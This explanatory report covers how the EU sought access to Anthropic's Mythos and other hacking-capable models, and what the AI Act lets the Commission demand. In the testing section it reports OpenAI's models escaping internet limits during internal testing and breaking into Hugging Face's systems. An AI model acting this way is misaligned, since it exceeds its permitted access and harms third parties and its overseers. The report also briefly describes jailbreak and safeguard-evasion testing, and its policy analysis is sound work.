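# Government access to frontier AI models for security testing: the European Commission and models that can be used for hacking

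## What does it mean for a government to test an AI model for hacking ability?

In government security testing, public bodies examine the most capable AI models to learn whether the models could help someone break into computer systems. This testing became urgent for European governments in 2026, when models such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, proved able to find and exploit software flaws largely on their own. A public body needs access to a model to test it, and the kind of access depends on what it wants to find out.

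### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, though definitions differ on borderline cases. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the most advanced models "available or under development", including models that no customer has used yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under that definition, an unchanged model can drop out of the category because its rivals improved. This is a little awkward for hacking, since a model that can break into a hospital's network keeps that ability when a better model appears.

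A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Developers of closed-weight models therefore keep the file on servers they control and sell access through an interface that lets customers send text and get text back. Developers of open-weight models publish the file. Either way, the model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a program that passes its text to a computer as commands, returns the result and lets it try again, sometimes for hours. A model working this way is called an agent.

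Safeguards are the measures a company uses to prevent users from getting dangerous answers from its model. The company can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. It can also restrict the model to chosen users, which is called structured access. Nearly all of these safeguards work only while the company itself runs the model. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks, and can usually retrain it until it stops refusing.

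Offensive cyber capability, the formal term for hacking ability, is the ability to find flaws in software, exploit them, and move through a network without permission. Defenders want many of the same skills. Suppose the software in a water pump copies each incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length. A message that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully written one can make the pump run the sender's instructions. A model that spots the missing check in the code can help the manufacturer write a patch or help an attacker write such a message. A safeguard that blocked every request to look for flaws would therefore stop the manufacturer as well as the attacker.

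Once the flaw is found, the attacker needs only one unpatched pump, while the defender has to write the patch, test it and install it on every pump in service. The European Commission judges that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to repair them, and that this favours attackers for now.

### Testing, monitoring and auditing

In a test, or evaluation, testers give a model tasks under known conditions and record the outcome. They might check whether the model can get from an ordinary employee's account to the main server of a cyber range, a simulated network in which attacks harm nobody. The result applies only to that version of the model, with the tools and time it was given.

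Monitoring continues after the test or the release and covers what people are doing with the model and whether its behaviour has changed. The company holds the usage records for a closed-weight model, so an outside body can see them only with the company's help or a legal power to demand them.

An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor may run tests, interview staff, or check that the model described in a safety report is the one the company released. How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only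 the first. They consider the top two not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered.

They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend matching the method to how quickly the subject changes, with deep periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as how a company makes safety decisions, a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

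A test can also miss a danger that lies outside the part of the system it covers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluations have examined models through an external interface before release. In 2026 OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during the company's internal testing and broke into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An outsider sending questions through an interface might well have measured the hacking ability behind that incident, but would not have seen the weakness in OpenAI's containment.

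### Ability, safeguards and theft

Even when everyone agrees that a government should "test the model", the phrase can refer to three different objects.

Government tests measure, among other things, what a model can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how well models find vulnerabilities, develop working exploits and automate the routine steps of an operation, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also run studies in which it gives novices or computer science students an AI model and measures whether they get further with a potentially harmful task. Such tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails to break into a simulated network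 may have had poor tools or too little time.

Safeguards also make a model's hacking ability hard to measure. If the model refuses a request for a working exploit, the tester learns almost nothing about whether it could have written one. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

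To test the safeguards, by contrast, testers need the model as customers will get it, with its filters on. They try to obtain forbidden help by disguising the request, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, or using a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past refusals. The AI Security Institute has separate research areas for how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks and how well current safeguards prevent misuse.

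The third thing a government can examine is how well the company protects the model's weights against theft. Questioning the model cannot reveal who can copy the weights or whether the company would notice. A security auditor has to examine the access controls, staff permissions and servers. Brundage and colleagues list information security, with model theft as an example, separately from the risk that people misuse a model through ordinary access. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators working inside a company could examine the protection of weights, but their own proposal does not cover it.

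A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. An outsider can do serious harm with a closed-weight model if the model has the ability and the outsider either defeats the safeguards or steals the weights. Even excellent safeguards therefore offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. Harm can also occur without an outsider, as in the Hugging Face incident, where the company's own agents did the damage.

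### Three reasons for wanting access

A public body may want access to check that a company is obeying the law. In the EU that law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act calls companies that develop models and place them on the EU market "providers", and it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber misuse. The regulator then examines the provider's claims and conduct as much as the model.

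A government may instead want early warning of a threat. It then needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do with this model or its imitators, even if nobody has broken a rule. The European Commission expects frontier capabilities to become more widely accessible, including to criminals, as open models improve. Testing today's restricted model is therefore a way to forecast which capabilities will later be widely available.

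A government may also want to use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before somebody else finds them. In that case it is a customer, and it can get what it needs without learning much about the model's risks.

A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. A Californian company announces a model that, in the company's own trials, found previously unknown flaws in the software that controls electrical substations. A power-grid operator, a regulator and a security service in one European country all ask for access.

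The operator wants to use the model to find flaws in its own control software. It needs a working account for months, filters that allow these requests, and a promise that nobody else will see the findings. It does not need the AI company's internal records, and others are responsible for assessing how the model would respond to a criminal.

Such an account would not help the regulator much. The regulator needs the company's risk assessment and the evidence behind it. It also needs the model as sold, so that its testers can attack the safeguards, and a version without safeguards, to check whether the company has understated what the model can do. It will ask how the company protects the weights. Because its findings may lead to a fine and a court case, it has to document its methods in enough detail for the company to contest them.

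The security service cares most about when it gets access, because testing after release would show it what hostile states may already know. It wants the model weeks before release, with safeguards off, and would like to test it against a replica of the national grid's control network, whose layout it will not show to a foreign company. That may mean testing on classified machines, which CAISI's agreements with developers allow, according to NIST. The service does not need evidence it can use in court, and it may never publish its findings.

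If the company gave all three the operator's account, the regulator and the security service would learn very little. The three also cannot easily pool their findings. The operator's months of patching produce no evidence about whether a criminal could get past the filters, and a secret finding is a weak basis for a fine if the company is not allowed to see it.

The Action Plan makes a similar distinction, but between only two kinds of testing. Evaluations that support compliance with the AI Act assess the risks a model poses and whether the provider's countermeasures work. Cyber resilience testing assesses whether a model suits a particular defensive job. The European Commission says that cyber resilience testing "requires different skills and resources", and plans a separate facility for each kind. It plans no separate facility for early warnings, which it expects to come from the body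 that evaluates risks. That could work, provided the body receives models early enough for a warning to be useful.

### Who the bodies are

Neither of the two best-known government testers is a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before and after release by agreement with their developers and advises the government on what it finds. It presents its tests as a basis for governments to decide whether and when to intervene, not as "government safety certificates", and says it never endorses a particular model as safe. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026 broke up the institute's former department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

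CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. It works with companies voluntarily and has close ties to the intelligence community. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). According to the same story, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has stopped publishing its research.

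Several institutions do this work in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, a broad category that includes frontier models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on those models. The European Commission says the powers for this work include evaluating models, requesting information from providers and applying sanctions.

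ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency since 2004, has a supporting role. Its *Who we are* page lists policy advice, certification schemes and help for member states. The agency has no part in enforcing the AI Act against providers, and its interest in frontier models is mainly defensive.

Member states also have their own cyber agencies, which warn their governments and help protect national networks. Germany's is the Federal Office for Information Security, known by its German initials, BSI. In April 2026 its president, Claudia Plattner, said the agency was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet been able to test it, the news agency dpa reported in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The BSI's knowledge of how the model worked came from conversations with its developers.

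## How did the Commission try to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, and what did it get?

Like the BSI, EU institutions had to rely on conversations when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, because none of them could try the model. The European Commission negotiated with the company through the spring and summer, and in September it confirmed that ENISA was testing a version of the model. The AI Office, which supervises companies such as Anthropic, does not appear to have received its own access.

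### The first release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and had no plans to make it generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

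Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because the model could be misused. Within a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had also written working attacks for many of these flaws without human guidance. Anthropic wanted better safeguards against dangerous output before any wide release, and it wanted defenders to start fixing flaws before other companies had similar models. It also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

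Britain was in a much better position than the EU. UK AISI had tested the model and published its assessment within a week of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The news outlet Politico asked officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic, and only the BSI confirmed that it had opened talks. ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office was already in regular contact with Anthropic, which had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but the office would not tell Politico whether they had discussed Mythos.

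Nationality does not fully explain who was left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect American banks and power plants, still had no access as of 21 April, although other US agencies were using the model.

Outsiders have offered two main explanations for why Anthropic chose the British institute over the AI Office. One is competence. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quoted Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with a British institute with a record of testing, and suggested that Anthropic wanted good testers, few leaks and little bureaucracy. The other explanation is that a company takes a risk when it shows a model to a body that can later fine it. Bertuzzi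 (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred the British institute because it has no regulatory power. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic does not seem to have publicly given either.

### Meetings in the spring, and OpenAI's offer

By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but reports differ on what it had asked for. Schaefer reported the Commission's digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that it had been trying to get access for weeks. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*, reported from the same day's briefing that the two sides had not yet begun to talk about access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a journalist asked Regnier directly whether the Commission had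 requested the model, and he avoided the question. The first clear report of a planned request dates from the end of May. The two sides may therefore have spent some of the early weeks on general discussion, before the Commission had made any request that Anthropic could refuse.

Meanwhile, political pressure grew. The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined because of the short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Raconteur reported that Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction".

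The officials at the May hearing were calmer. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, confirmed that talks had not given the Commission access to Mythos, but her main worry was that other models would soon have the same abilities. It also reports that Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted to "de-mystify the myth that this discussion is all about Mythos" and pointed to the basic security measures that EU law already requires.

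On 11 May OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, offered the EU its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was then in a limited preview for vetted security teams. The offer covered businesses, governments, cyber authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give the AI Office access to both GPT-5.5 and the Cyber version. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, argued that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI also had other reasons to seek goodwill in Brussels. According to Raconteur, the EU was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which would bring extra legal duties.

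OpenAI's offer made Anthropic's position harder to defend, since UK AISI had found the two companies' models about equally capable at cyber tasks and OpenAI evidently thought it could manage the risk of sharing its model with the EU. But the Commission may not have been ready for either model. It had not decided whether the AI Office, ENISA or its own digital department would get OpenAI's. When Politico asked what would stop the wrong people from getting access, Regnier said only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions.

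### The offer to ENISA

Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May. They planned to ask for access to Mythos at a meeting on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* puts the meeting on 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

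ENISA did not yet have access on 1 June, though many headlines treated the offer as access. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* quoted an ENISA spokesperson as saying that access had "been offered but the conditions are still being agreed". A Commission official said in Löw's *Anthropic Opens Mythos AI Hacking Model to EU Review* (2026) that the EU first had to set up internal procedures and security safeguards for using the model. A source close to the talks said in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the task was to build a framework that guaranteed "secure access". No public account sets out what that framework contained, but it could have covered who at ENISA might use the model, on which machines, and what would happen to the flaws they found.

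At least one of the conditions concerned the EU's own secrets. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the two sides were negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. If ENISA wanted to check the software behind a government network, for example, it might have to send the code, and any flaws the model found in it, to a system run by an American company. The Next Web speculated that other likely sticking points were data sovereignty, limits on sharing findings with member states and the range of systems ENISA could test.

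Regnier said the Commission wanted access because it needed "a clear picture on the potential risks", and added that other powerful models would follow Mythos.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement did not name the organisations, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations* cites a Financial Times report that they included ENISA, NATO and participants from France, Germany, Italy, Spain and several other EU countries. Some European organisations may therefore have been using the model well before ENISA, the EU's agency.

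Later in June, the US government issued an order barring foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched Mythos 5 off worldwide until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

On 7 July Bertuzzi wrote that ENISA and other European authorities had already "gained restricted access" through Glasswing. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's confirmation two months later, which other outlets treated as the end of the wait for access. He may have counted the offer as access, or ENISA may have had unannounced, limited use of the older Preview. The first seems more likely, because the September reports describe ENISA as having only just begun.

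Anthropic appeared before the Parliament's committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for the head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. He said the company welcomed its "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, said afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe" (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

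On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the time went

Nearly eight weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos and the offer to ENISA, and more than fourteen between the offer and the confirmation. The two delays probably had different causes.

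Anthropic decided who got the model in the first period and gave it to UK AISI but not the EU, though how freely it decided is less certain. Schaefer reported on 12 May that Washington had so far opposed any wider access on security grounds, and Anthropic listed the US government among those it had worked with before the June expansion. It is reasonable to infer that American objections delayed the offer to Europe, but no official on either side has confirmed this, and the reported objection was to expansion in general, with no mention of ENISA.

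Responsibility for the delay after the offer is harder to assign. EU officials acknowledged that the EU had security arrangements to make, but nobody has said when those were ready. The two sides also wrangled for months over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither side has published its demands.

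The US order directly explains the delay for part of June at most, but its effects may have lasted longer. Techzine also reported that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations after 30 June, while Bertuzzi wrote that the end of the order restored global access to Anthropic's models. If Techzine is right, ENISA was still waiting for an exception, though it is unclear whether from Anthropic or the US government. Either way, no public document explains the ten weeks between the end of the order and the confirmation.

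The AI Act may have helped in the final stage. The Commission's power to demand access to models took effect on 2 August, and Regnier had said in May that the Commission would then "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the power took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the power took effect. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that the Commission has not said whether legal or political pressure made a difference.

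### What ENISA received

Only one EU body, ENISA, got access, and only to Mythos 5. The Commission's spokesperson said ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that UK AISI had not received that version either, so this was probably not a restriction specific to the EU. ENISA's model was still newer than the one under discussion in June, when Glasswing members were using Mythos Preview.

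ENISA, like the other members of Glasswing, may use the model only for defence, though this can include many simulated attacks. Anthropic expected Glasswing partners to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and carry out penetration tests, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission. ENISA could presumably do the same with systems it is allowed to examine.

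The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests measure the model's full ability or the strength of its usual safeguards. Anthropic declined to comment on the access. The two sides do not appear to have disclosed how long the access lasts, whether ENISA pays, whether it may share findings with national agencies such as the BSI, or how they settled the question of Anthropic's access to EU systems. The list price for Glasswing participants who had used up their credits was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received from it.

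OpenAI gave ENISA access more quickly. ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), and it had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September. Access to Mythos took five months, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI and the EU had been working together since May, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, whereas Anthropic had never made Mythos generally available. Even a week after release is late for early warning. The September announcement mentioned only ENISA, so it is also unclear what happened to the AI Office's share of OpenAI's offer.

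### Defensive use or an AI Act evaluation?

The Next Web called ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the AI Act being applied, and described ENISA as a European regulator examining models under Article 55. This is almost certainly wrong, because Article 55 places duties on providers, and the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces them.

The way ENISA got the model also suggests that the access is meant for defence. Anthropic provided it through its own programme, on the condition that it be used only for defence. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company and did not mention a formal request under the Act. Elsewhere, the same article in The Next Web described the arrangement as voluntary, which fits the evidence much better.

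The European Commission's Action Plan of July 2026 supports this reading. It assigns the planned facility for cyber resilience testing to ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. This facility is separate from the one for AI Act evaluations. But it did not yet exist, and the plan does not discuss ENISA's tests of Mythos. No official appears to have explicitly classified those tests, but they closely match the plan's description of defensive testing, and nothing about them resembles a legal investigation.

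The main evidence on the other side is Regnier's remark in June about getting a clear picture of the risks, which sounds more like a regulator's aim than a defender's. ENISA could serve that aim informally. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a written reply in which Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that ENISA supports the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. If ENISA's testers found that Mythos was more dangerous than Anthropic had claimed, they could tell the AI Office, provided the access terms allowed it. The AI Office would probably then want to make its own request for the model, under conditions it chose and could defend in court.

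### Since September

The EU may since have gained access to Mythos 5.1 without an announcement. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its programmes for security professionals into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and "new models moving forward". Anthropic said existing Glasswing members would move to a tier called Specialized Access. If ENISA is a member, as the reports from June and September indicate, it should now be entitled to Mythos 5.1, which it lacked in September, and to later versions. But Anthropic did not mention ENISA, and neither the agency nor the Commission appears to have confirmed the change.

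ENISA also does not appear to have published any results from its tests of Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra by early December. This is weak evidence about what it found, because an agency that discovers an unpatched flaw in widely used software has good reason to tell the manufacturer first and publish nothing until a fix is ready. Some of the flaws that Mythos found in April were in programs that run on most of the world's servers.

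## What can the Commission legally demand from a provider?

ENISA got Mythos 5 because Anthropic agreed to share it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers under the AI Act that do not require a company's agreement. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine a provider that refuses. Each power has conditions, and all of them are for enforcing the Act and investigating risks, so the Commission cannot use them to obtain a model for defensive work like the work ENISA appears to be doing with Mythos.

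### Which models count as a systemic risk

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on these models. The impact can arise because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These risks include hacking, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as "cyber offence", alongside chemical and biological incidents and loss of control.

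Under Article 51, a model can enter the category by having "high impact capabilities", as shown by benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A data centre doing a billion billion of these per second would take about 116 days to do that many.

The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, even if its training used less computing power. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The Commission also mentions the number of users and the model's access to tools, and adds in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This route could matter a good deal for hacking, because a fairly small model that works well as an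 agent may be more dangerous than a larger one that only answers questions.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it, which can happen during training. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

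The computing threshold is a crude measure. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, but they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. For catching models that can hack, covering too many models is better than covering too few, though it spreads the AI Office's attention over more companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

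The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, regardless of nationality. Whether they also apply to unreleased models is disputed.

### The provider's four duties

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberately attacking it and recording the results. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, including protection against theft of the model's weights.

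The company therefore does most of the testing, and the regulator checks its work. This makes sense when the company knows the model best, but it means the regulator depends on tests that the company designed and ran.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

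### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies have wide latitude in interpreting words such as "adequate" and "state of the art". The voluntary Code of Practice turns these words into specific commitments, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the four duties in Article 55.

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will judge risks and which protections it will add as its models become more capable. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

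The company then writes a Model Report on the particular model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and giving the results of its evaluations. The report also compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. For a hacking test, the AI Office could therefore read what the model tried instead of relying on a score.

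The AI Office may have little time to read the report before a model's release. The company must write the report before placing the model on the market, but only has to submit it "by the time" it does so. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) after release, provided it sends a shorter interim version without delay. The company may also black out passages if national security laws require it to, and for an American company those could presumably be American laws.

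Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The Institute lists two exemptions, which apply if the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe or has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

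Measure 7.4 of the Code requires the company to include any available reports from the outside evaluators in the Model Report it gives the AI Office, and to explain its choice of evaluators. If it used none, it must explain which exemption applied. This requirement is useful, but the company chooses who evaluates it, and confidentiality agreements can limit what the evaluators pass on.

Outside testing continues after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories may not train their models on these tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

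The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory must report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and in a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Both deadlines run from when the signatory learns of the model's involvement, or suspects it and is reasonably likely to be right. The five-day deadline explicitly covers the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

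All of this gives the AI Office a lot to read, but no model to test. For that it needs Article 92.

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same four duties and is subject to the same Commission powers, but Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could, for instance, use a different reporting format or another method of outside testing, but it would still have to report serious incidents. Once there is a European harmonised standard, the provider could also show compliance by meeting that standard.

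Signing the Code may also help a company that later breaks the law, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act does not specify any reduction. Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act.

### Questions, alerts and documents

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the company. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before the AI Office requests information, access or a change to the model, but the AI Office may skip it.

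The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can issue a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and at least a simple majority of its members must support the alert (31 if all 60 seats are filled).

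The Commission can act on an alert but does not have to, and it can also act without one. People who work with a provider can report possible violations through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can lodge a complaint about its provider.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents or information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that the Act already requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. For a model with strong hacking ability, that might include the full records of the company's own cyber tests. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, exactly what it wants, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request, if the panel gives good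 reasons and needs the information for its work.

### Testing the model

Documents cannot answer every question, especially whether the company's own tests were any good. Article 92 therefore allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. It can do this on either of two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states.

One purpose is to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The AI Office would normally have to ask for documents first and be able to explain what remained unclear after reading them.

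The other ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It covers only models in the systemic-risk category, and it requires neither an earlier request for documents nor a suspicion by the AI Office that the company has broken a rule. It therefore better suits a new model with surprising hacking ability, whose maker may have done everything the law requires.

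The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, is the interface that ordinary customers use. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for failing to do so.

Article 92 leaves the details to implementing rules, which the Commission published in draft in March 2026. The law firm CMS, in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), pointed out how broad the access could be. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft needed "significant improvements". The Commission adopted the final version, Commission Implementing Regulation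 (EU) 2026/1755, on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Article 92 powers began to apply.

Under the regulation, access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can extend to every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matters for hacking tests because an agent may need thousands of exchanges with the model to get through a simulated network.

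The Commission's demands must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If it wanted to know whether criminals could get past a model's refusals, it would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights. It could more easily justify access to the servers if it was checking how well the provider protected those weights from theft.

The Commission can probably demand a version of the model without safeguards, though the regulation does not mention one and a provider might contest the demand. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", as refusals would in a test of hacking ability. The provision on employee-level access also supports the demand if the company's own staff have a version that does not refuse.

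The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as needed to protect confidentiality and the integrity of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could learn which tasks the Commission uses and train its next model to do well on them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing instead of its own staff, which could be important for an office that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter thought too small. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly and choose other experts through an open call or a procurement procedure. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could limit the choice of experts, because the field is small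 and many of the best testers have worked for the companies whose models they would examine. Experts must protect confidential information, and the provider can object to an appointment by submitting reasons to the Commission.

A provider might challenge some of this in court, because an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add powers to it, and Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The Commission has a good answer, since the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad and source code is only an example.

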